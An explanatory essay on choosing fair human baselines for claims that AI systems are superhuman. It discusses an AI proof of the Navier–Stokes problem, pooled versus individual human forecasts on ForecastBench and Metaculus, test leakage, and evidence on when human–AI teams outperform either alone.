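In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that, under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The question is roughly 90 years old, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one other had been solved before, according to Scientific American. Quanta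 Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a computer has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics.

An unsolved problem is a strong baseline only if capable people have tried hard to solve it. Mathematicians publish many questions that hardly anyone works on, and a specialist might be able to answer one of those in a week. The Navier–Stokes problem meets this condition because it was famous, had a large prize, and leading mathematicians had worked on it for decades.

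The proof still doesn't show that the system was better than mathematicians at hard problems in general. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked most promising. A general comparison would have to count the problems the agents failed to solve. OpenAI's researchers also guided the work. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and used another AI system to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

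The independence of the work is also disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had used on a related one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. If the method reached the system in some form, the proof would still be new, but it would be weaker evidence that the system could outdo mathematicians without their help.

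The two sides also put in very different amounts of effort. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time, and the proof came 88 hours after the first ones started. That is at most about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison estimated that the text generated for all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of another OpenAI model. That implies about $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes share.

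No mathematician has 440 years to spend on a problem, so the result doesn't show that one agent is better than one mathematician. The baseline could instead be everyone who has ever worked on the problem. If 50 specialists had each given it a fifth of their time for 90 years, they would have spent 900 years on it, about twice as much as the agents. But they would mostly have worked separately, and nobody has organized thousands of mathematicians to work on one problem and share every promising idea within hours.

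A smaller result from the same project is more useful for a comparison with individuals. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and solved it for the case with no outside force. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as one person works full-time in two and a half years. An agent can read and write much faster than a person, so an agent-hour is not equivalent to a human hour. But many mathematicians have spent more than two and a half years on a single problem, and none had published a solution to this one.

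## Comparing with pooled human judgments

A pooled baseline is the right choice when a group already makes the decision. For example, three judges decide an appeal by vote, and an airline may set its fuel budget from the average of several analysts' price forecasts. An AI system that would replace such a group has to outperform the group, not just its typical member. A claim about the best people can do together, like the one in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, also needs a pooled baseline.

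A pooled baseline is too strict when one person normally decides alone. If a single radiologist reads a hospital's scans at night, software that does better than the radiologist would help patients, even if three radiologists together would do better than the software.

The baseline group should match the real group as closely as possible, including in its size, its members' skill and how it reaches an answer.

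### Why pooling works and where it stops

Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, and the majority answer counts. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If five people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. An AI system that scores 80% is therefore more accurate than each person but less accurate than their majority vote.

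Majority voting lowers accuracy when most people get the question wrong. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time. This can happen with trick questions or with photographs that researchers picked because people misjudge them.

When people give numbers, the group's answer can be their average. Suppose each person's error varies around zero with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n people's errors has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

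ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as more people join. The first comes from errors that people share, and it sets a floor.

For example, say several surveyors estimate the cost of repairing a roof, and each surveyor's error has a standard deviation of $10,000. The table shows the standard deviation of the error in their average estimate.

| Surveyors | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.3) |
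|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $4,500 | $6,600 |
| 10 | $3,200 | $6,100 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| No limit | $0 | $5,500 |

If the correlation between surveyors' errors is 0.3, pooling estimates from an unlimited number of them is no more accurate than pooling estimates from about three surveyors whose errors are unrelated (1/0.3 = 3.3). Surveyors might share errors because they all use the same out-of-date price list.

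A pool of similar people can therefore be an easy baseline to beat, even if it is large. A tester can check for this similarity by counting how often members of the pool miss the same questions. Low individual skill also limits a pool, which is why the combined judgments of ten students in the 2018 face study were still less accurate than those of one typical examiner.

### Averaging, voting and discussion

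The method of pooling can change the answer. Suppose three managers estimate the chance that a shipment will arrive by Friday. Two say 60%, and the third, who has just heard that the port is closed, says 5%. The majority forecast is that the shipment will arrive, and the median (the middle forecast) is also above half, at 60%. The average is 42%, which means the shipment probably won't arrive.

If the managers talk first, the third mentions the port closure and everyone moves to about 5%. Discussion lets one person's knowledge reach the whole group, which averaging does only weakly. But if the closure is a false rumor, discussion spreads the error to everyone, while averaging would have reduced its effect.

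An average of forecasts can also be too close to 50%. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that makes an event four times as likely to happen as not, so each forecasts 80%. Anyone who had both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is 80%. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by moving a pooled forecast further from 50%, which is called extremizing. But if both people got their evidence from the same newspaper article, 80% would be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

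A median of separate answers may not be the best a group can do. It suits a comparison with an organization that collects forecasts by survey, but a comparison with a jury or committee needs a baseline in which the members talk to each other.

### A disputed claim from 2024

Forecasting is a good test of pooled baselines because organizations already pool forecasts, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an event, and the price serves as the event's estimated probability. The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction.

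In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced a superhuman forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. On 177 past Metaculus questions, they reported an accuracy of 87.7% for the bot and 87.0% for the crowd, a difference of about one question. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, since forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as correct if the event happens.

Because the questions were about past events, the bot might have had access to the answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happened in studies from that period. Some questions had been settled before the model's training data ended, so the data could have included the outcome. Searches for background news also sometimes returned documents containing information from after the event. For example, a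 search about whether a minister will resign by June might return an article from May with a link, added in July, to a story about the minister's successor. The lead was one question, so two leaked answers would have been enough to change the verdict.

Lee and colleagues' source for the leakage through search results is a 2024 response by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, two of the bot's creators, so the team seems to have acknowledged at least that problem. The comparison was too close, and the leakage too likely, to support a claim of superhuman forecasting. Today's systems are much better, and their tests avoid leakage by asking only about future events.

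### ForecastBench and the superforecaster median

The best-known of these tests is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its original design in *ForecastBench*. Every two weeks, an automated system releases a new set of questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each set originally had 1,000 questions and now has 500.

Half the current questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" The other half are dataset questions, which the system generates from regularly updated data. One might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month.

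The measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The original version scored forecasts on open market questions against the market's latest forecast, because there was no outcome yet. An AI system that correctly disagreed with the crowd would therefore lose points until the question resolved.

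In 2024, a group from the general public and a group of superforecasters, people who had consistently done well in forecasting tournaments, answered a sample of 200 questions. Lee and colleagues report that each person answered 20 questions. The researchers took each group's median forecast for each question, which gave them one pooled baseline from lay people and another from top performers.

The superforecaster median scored 0.096 and the public median 0.121. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, scored 0.122, even though it could see the market's forecast on market questions. The model was about level with a crowd of people who had little or no forecasting experience. Lee and colleagues think it was probably already well ahead of the average individual in that crowd.

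*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that by October 2025 the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. The superforecaster median was still first, with a score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, which is why the superforecasters' score had changed even though they had made no new forecasts.

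In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best was from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list that covers only dataset questions.

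The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. That seems right for the comparison it made, but the humans had answered their questions two years earlier. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, and no later system could either. The institute compares these systems with the superforecasters indirectly, through other models that forecast some of the same questions as each.

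Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on the 2024 questions and an old model scored 0.15. On the 2026 questions, the old model scored 0.12 and a new model scored 0.07. The old model's score improved by 0.03, so the 2026 questions look easier by that amount. Adding 0.03 to the new model's score gives 0.10, the same as the superforecasters' score.

This assumes that the old model was equally good both times. If its knowledge was out of date by 2026, it would do worse on the later questions, which would make them look harder than they were. With up-to-date knowledge it might have scored 0.10 in 2026, which would make the later questions 0.05 easier and put the new model at 0.12, behind the people. Dataset questions include the current value of whatever they ask about, which reduces this risk. For market questions, the institute measures difficulty by the market's own accuracy, so the comparison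 doesn't depend on an old model in the same way.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is serious. *Not So Fast* cites randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier research program, in which teams consistently did better than individuals. If discussion helps superforecasters, a median of their separate answers understates what they can do together. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would fix the problem of old forecasts but not the lack of discussion, unless the participants could confer.

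### When the AI can see the market price

An AI system can do well on market questions by copying the market. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Its score on those questions mostly measured the accuracy of the market, which is a pool of human judgments.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the market price as the baseline. By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So a system can match the best pooled human forecast in the test and still add nothing to the market price, which anyone can look up.

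A developer who wants to show that a system adds information beyond the market price should compare the system's forecast with the price at the time of the forecast. It is fair to let the system see the price in this comparison, because a trader would see it too. To measure the system's own judgment, the developer should hide the price and block searches for it.

Market prices are also becoming less useful as a human baseline. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) mentions a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The claim may be exaggerated, but a price that partly reflects AI trades no longer measures pooled human judgment.

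### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus regularly compares AI systems with people on the same questions at nearly the same time. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes an early 2026 tournament in which ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 questions that bots also answered. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their excellent records on the site.

Each group's team forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. The ten bots were those that had done best on a separate set of questions, which avoids the bias of picking winners from the test itself. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see the Pros' answers.

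The score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where each probability is the one the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 50% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(1.2), or about +18. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about −22.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20.03, which means the Pros typically gave about 22% more probability to the outcome that occurred. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' typical advantage was only about 1%. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

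*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following tournament, again with no significant difference. These results are stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because the people and the machines answered the same questions and the people's forecasts were current.

Comparing individuals gave a different picture. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. By the summer, only four did, and bots took four of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup that August. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the competing bots.)

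Nearly every Pro beat every bot in the spring, yet the two teams were almost level. One likely reason is that the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions in comments. Each Pro's individual score already included some of the benefit of pooling, so combining the ten forecasts added less. The bots worked separately, so more of their errors could cancel out when their forecasts were combined. To measure how good one Pro is alone, a tester would have to hide the others' forecasts.

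*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. That is a reasonable reading of the results from late 2026 when AI forecasters are compared with individuals, though the best Pros were still slightly ahead of the best bots in Metaculus's summer tournament. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI forecasters equal a pool of top forecasters, but not that they beat one.

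### Whether to pool the machine's answers too

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the October 2025 results objected that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of many superforecasters. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

When a crowd's pooled forecast is an average, its Brier score on any question equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two people say 90% and 50%, and the event happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference, 0.04, is the variance (each forecast is 0.2 from the average, and 0.2² = 0.04). The crowd's advantage over its average member therefore grows as people disagree more. ForecastBench uses medians, for which the formula isn't exact, but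 the effect is usually similar.

A claim that a model forecasts better than a person requires a comparison with individual forecasters. If the claim is that a company could replace its forecasting panel with the model, the fair baseline is the panel's pooled forecast, even though it combines the judgments of several people.

The company should also be free to pool the machine's answers, as it would in practice. Running a model ten times costs little, while a team of superforecasters, Alexander notes, would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The leading systems already do this. Cassi's combines forecasts from several models, and each of Metaculus's own bots makes five forecasts per question and submits a combination. The reader's objection applies to GPT-4.5 in 2025 but hardly to Cassi's 2026 result, which compared pooled machine forecasts with pooled human ones.

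Averaging repeated answers from one model usually helps less than averaging answers from different people, because the model tends to make the same mistakes each time. As an illustration, errors might have a correlation of 0.8 between the model's answers and 0.3 between people's. With five answers, the formula above then gives a 16% reduction in error variance for the model and 56% for the people.

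Different models should have less in common, and Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study. They compared the median forecast of 12 language models with the median of 925 people on 31 questions from a three-month tournament. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the two crowds were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Karger and colleagues point out that with only 31 questions, the models might have been noticeably worse without the study detecting it.

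The models also shared a bias. On average they gave probabilities above 50%, although only about half of the events happened. Adding more models with the same bias would not have removed it.

Metaculus also found a limit to pooling bots. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots added as a team grows. Shared errors may explain why adding the third through tenth bots helped so little. Of the ten best bots whose makers answered a survey, not counting Metaculus's own, nine used GPT-5.4 for at least part of their final forecast.

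A developer who pools a machine's answers should choose the number of runs, the models and the method of combining them before the outcomes are known. Trying every team size and reporting the best would bring back the top-score bias, this time in the machine's favor. In Metaculus's spring data, a team of four bots had the highest score, but Metaculus based its headline result on a team of ten, the size it had used in earlier seasons.

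## Comparing with people and machines working together

A person and a machine working together can be more accurate than the machine alone, even if the machine beats every person in the test. This happens when the person gets some cases right that the machine gets wrong. Comparing the machine with such a team therefore shows whether people still contribute something the machine lacks, which a comparison with people working alone can't show.

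In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call any improvement over the person alone "human augmentation". They reserve "human–AI synergy" for a team result better than both the person's and the machine's. In the birdsong example, where the app scored 80 and the average ecologist 74, a team score of 77 would be augmentation without synergy, and 90 would be both. Others call synergy "complementarity", which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines as a team error lower than both the person's and the machine's.

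The team's score is the one to use when a person will make the final decision in practice, for instance because the law requires an official to sign every decision. It can also show whether that requirement reduces accuracy.

### Can a machine be superhuman if people still improve it?

In the ordinary sense of the word, an AI system can be superhuman even if a person working with it does better than the system alone. "Superhuman" compares a machine with people, and a team that includes the machine is not a group of people. A second, weaker program might also improve the machine's answers, but that would not be evidence that the machine was worse than humans. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) describes how the chess champion Garry Kasparov, after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, introduced what became known as centaur chess, in which a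 person consults a computer during the game. If such a team beat a chess program, that would not show that an unaided person could beat it.

The argument for comparing a system with people and machines working together is that people often take "superhuman" to mean that humans are no longer needed. If the team is more accurate than the system alone, that inference is false, and an employer who acts on it will get worse results. Genewein and colleagues account for this concern in their alternative definition of ASI as a system that does practically as well alone as with a large group of people.

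The first answer fits the word "superhuman" better, but the second covers something a buyer needs to know. A developer can satisfy both by reporting two results, such as "more accurate than all 40 examiners we tested, and more accurate still when averaged with one of them". If a team fails to beat the machine alone, the result is harder to interpret, because the people may have had nothing to add, or the way they worked with the machine may have kept them from using what they knew.

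### Averaging a person's rating with a machine's score

Fusion avoids part of that problem because neither partner sees the other's answer. The machine's similarity scores first have to be on the same scale as the person's ratings. If people rate pairs of faces from −3 to +3, the usual conversion is

rescaled score = 6 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) − 3

so the machine's lowest score becomes −3 and its highest becomes +3. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

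| Pair | Truth | Machine's score | Rescaled | Person's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same person | 0.80 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | same person | 0.40 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | different people | 0.50 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | different people | 0.20 | −3 | +1 | −1 |

The machine wrongly puts pair 3 above pair 2, and the person wrongly puts pair 4 above pair 1. Each has an AUC of 0.75. In the averages, both same-person pairs are above both different-person pairs, so the AUC is 1.0. Averaging works here only because the mistakes are different. If the person had also put pair 3 above pair 2, pair 3 would still be above pair 2 in the averages.

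In the 2018 face study, fusing one examiner with the best algorithm gave a median AUC of 1.0. In their 2025 reanalysis, *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips and colleagues investigated which partners benefit from fusion. They used the 2018 data and an older test in which 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, judged 84 pairs of faces. For every possible partnership, they subtracted the better partner's AUC from the fused AUC.

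The benefit was smaller when the partners' accuracy differed more. In the 2018 data, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the benefit was −0.70 for pairs of people and −0.85 for pairs of a person and the machine. In the 84-pair test, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.90. Each test had only one machine, and most people scored below it, so the person-machine result mainly means that more accurate people were more useful partners.

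Phillips and colleagues call the range of accuracy gaps between person and machine within which fusion helps the "critical fusion zone". In the 84-pair test, the zone was 0.092 wide and the machine's AUC was 0.947, so a person generally had to score at least 0.855 to improve on it. In the 2018 data, the zone was 0.188 wide and the machine's AUC was 0.958, so a person with an AUC of 0.770 could help. The median super-recognizer was well above that limit, the median fingerprint examiner just below it, and the median student far below it.

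A simple model explains why there is a limit. Suppose the two partners' errors are unrelated and average zero, and the person's typical error is k times as large as the machine's. The error variance of their average is then

(1 + k²)/4

times the machine's own. This is less than 1 only if k is below √3, or about 1.7. A person whose errors are three times as large as the machine's would make the average 2.5 times as variable as the machine alone.

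But this limit assumes that both partners get equal weight. If the same person's rating counted for 10% and the machine's for 90%, the variance would be 0.9² + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9 times the machine's, a small improvement. The reanalysis tested only equal weights, so people outside its critical fusion zone might still have helped if their ratings had counted for less.

The zone will probably shrink as machines improve, because a better machine leaves fewer mistakes to correct. If the 2018 zone kept its width of 0.188, a machine with an AUC of 0.99 would need partners who score at least 0.80, and a narrower zone would raise that minimum. It is hard to predict how much the zone will shrink, because it was twice as wide in one test as in the other even though the two machines were almost equally accurate.

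Fusing the machine's answers with only some people's works better than fusing them with everyone's. When Phillips and colleagues fused each of the 73 people with the machine in the 84-pair test, the average AUC rose from 0.947 to 0.962, but 18 of the partnerships did worse than the machine alone. When they fused only the people inside the zone and used the machine's answers in place of everyone else's, the average was 0.969 and no result was below the machine's. They chose the zone's limit that gave the best results on these data, so a new group would probably benefit somewhat less. A laboratory would also need to measure each examiner's accuracy in advance, which takes far more than 20 pairs.

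### Choosing whose answer to use

Averaging doesn't work for answers such as names or dates, so researchers also try to pick the better answer to each question. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared groups of three people with AI models on 3,957 questions, including fact-checking and spotting unsafe actions. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to choose would score 78.0%.

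Human errors were also less correlated with model errors (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were with each other (0.60).

The 78% is an upper limit, and part of it is luck. On yes-or-no questions that the model gets wrong, a person guessing at random will be right half the time, but nobody could know in advance when to choose the guess over the model's answer. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the two answers, mostly based on how confident the people and the model were. Even when they picked the best method for each setting after seeing the test results, the combined answers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

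Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a similar result in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini, a weaker model than today's best. The model alone scored 68.9%, and the best combination with untrained people scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when it needed help. Both studies recruited their participants online, and specialists might have contributed more.

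### When people see the machine's answer

Outside the laboratory, people usually see the machine's answer before giving their own. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this arrangement with 160 Americans. Each person first judged 40 pairs of faces alone, then judged another 40 while the screen showed an answer, "same" or "different", that appeared to come from a face recognition system. The researchers correctly told participants that the system was 95% accurate. It got two of the 40 pairs wrong, one showing the same person and one showing different people.

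Average accuracy rose from 82.2% without help to 91.3% with it. But participants could have scored 95% by copying every answer.

A person working with the system can err by overruling a correct answer or accepting a wrong one. According to the published averages, participants with the system's help got about 3.5 of the 40 pairs wrong. They corrected about 1.1 of the system's two mistakes and accepted the other 0.9. The remaining 2.6 errors must have come from overruling correct answers, so participants introduced more errors than they corrected.

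Participants overruled only about 7% of the system's correct answers, but there were 38 correct answers and only two mistakes to fix. To match the system's accuracy, they would have had to overrule no more than about 3% of the correct answers. This limit falls as a system becomes more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes for people to fix.

Seeing a wrong answer for a pair also seems to have made people worse at judging that pair. Participants got about 1.55 out of two such pairs right without help, compared with 1.1 when the wrong answer was on the screen. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which people's judgments shifted toward an algorithm's labels even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

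The 130 participants who said they trusted the system improved more than the 30 who didn't, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes. Telling staff to trust a system more could therefore raise their average score while making them less useful as a check on it.

Of the 160 participants, 74 matched or beat the system, and 15 scored 100%. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people who are good with faces and also trust automation may suit jobs of this kind. That is plausible, but a perfect score on 40 pairs is weak evidence of a person's accuracy. Someone whose true accuracy with help was 95% would score 100% about 13% of the time. Three participants scored 100% without help, and none of them did so again with help. To find people who reliably improve on the system, an employer would have to test the high scorers again.

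The experiment also differed from real work. The system got four pairs wrong across the whole test. Two were real mistakes by an algorithm, and the researchers added the other two from pairs that the algorithm had found difficult. Current systems make fewer errors on good photographs, and their remaining errors may be harder for people to notice.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, 2026) used an algorithm's actual answers, which were about 93% accurate. They report that in the earlier face-matching studies they reviewed, people with AI help never surpassed the AI's accuracy on average. In their first experiment, 30 of 94 participants beat the algorithm when they saw its answers and believed it was 95% accurate, but 30 also beat it on pairs they judged without seeing its answers. Counting the people who beat the algorithm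 with its help can't show that the team works unless the researcher also counts how many would have beaten it alone.

A tester can separate these effects by asking each person for an answer, showing them the machine's, and then letting them revise their own. This gives four scores on the same cases: the person alone, the machine alone, their independent answers combined, and the person's final answer. If the combined answers beat the machine but the final answers don't, the person had useful knowledge, but the way they worked with the machine kept it from improving the final answers enough.

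### Results across hundreds of experiments

Face matching is not an unusual case. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different measures on one scale, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

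Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Choosing the better of the two after seeing the results sets the standard slightly too high when their scores are close, for the same reason that the top score in a group overstates the best person's ability.

Teams lost accuracy when they chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks often let people supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In the decision tasks, the person and the machine usually each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two decisions.

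The relative ability of people and the AI mattered even more. Teams did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, people classifying photographs of birds got 81% right, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55%, the AI got 73%, and the two together got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are close to guessing can't tell which of its answers need correcting.

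A system that is superhuman compared with its users is, by definition, in the group where teams tended to do worse. This result is only an average, and in nearly all of these experiments the person made the final decision. Still, an organization can't assume that human review will make such a system more accurate.

Later evidence is mostly similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others hadn't tested the AI alone. When a study reports that AI "improves human performance", readers should check whether it tested the AI alone, since the AI might have done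 better without the human.

The AI agents could have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI system found no mistakes in the scores taken from another 30. Excluding unusual experiments reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Teams did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

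The problem may lie with the experiments rather than with people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers from the first review. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

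The estimated effect was positive (g = 0.30) when people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, but clearly negative (g = −0.31) when they got explanations without feedback. That makes sense, because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and feedback helps people learn which explanations to believe. But the positive estimate is based on only 24 comparisons, its margin of error includes zero, and no experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback. Berger and colleagues have good reason to run experiments that do, but they don't yet have strong evidence that adding feedback would turn the negative effect positive.

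Some recent teams of people and machines have outperformed both the people and the machines working separately. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who saw a language model's suggestions for ordering stock scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the two working separately (0.484). Both the people and the model also had advice from a conventional ordering formula, so the result is for a combination of people, model and formula.

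In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. A conversation can help someone reason through a problem in a way that a "same" or "different" label cannot.

Other kinds of help can still make people less useful as a check. Shi and colleagues showed participants three possible answers from a model, in random order and with reasons. On questions that the model got wrong on its own, the accuracy of groups of three fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy rose on questions that the model got right, so their overall score hardly changed and would not by itself have shown the loss of independent judgment.

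### Proposals to evaluate teams

Haupt and Brynjolfsson want AI developers to routinely test teams of people and AI systems. They call these tests "centaur evaluations" in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025) and in another version of the paper, *A Case for Centaur Evaluations*. They argue that such tests can be more realistic and can measure qualities that matter only to a user, such as whether an explanation is helpful.

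Supporters of comparing AI systems with human-machine teams also make an economic argument. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that workers keep more bargaining power when AI extends what they can do than when it imitates them. By this reasoning, developers who compete on tests of machines working alone will build machines that replace people.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes how to score a team of people and machines. It treats performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing and L is minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the score for the machine alone, and setting K to zero gives the score for the person alone. Suppose a machine alone scores 80 on a set of legal summaries, five minutes of a lawyer's time raises the score to 85, and another 25 minutes raises it to 86. The lawyer is still useful after the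 first five minutes, but a firm would probably pay for only those five. Scoring the team this way shows how much people add as well as whether they add anything. The lab was still preparing its own evaluations when it published the description.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first test in software engineering. Programmers would fix real bugs in public software under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. The test would measure the quality of the work, how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and whether their ability to program without it improved or declined.

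Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of lone machines, which are fast and cheap, as the first stage. Simulated users would come next, and real people would take part mainly when a system was close to release. They point out that some safety tests already look at people working with AI, because the danger of a system that could help design a weapon depends on what a person can do with it.

The most obvious objection is that recruiting people for each new model takes time, and developers release models often. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing testing platforms and using simulated people for early trials, but they acknowledge that simulations probably underrepresent the tiredness, bias and variety of real users. A simulated partner could also accept or overrule the AI's answers for quite different reasons than a real person would.

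Results would also depend on who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues reply that large samples and standard experimental methods can handle this variation, and they propose measuring participants' skill at working with AI. Still, a report of a team score needs the same details about participants as a report of any human baseline, because a developer could raise the score without improving the model, by recruiting experts or training participants to use its product.

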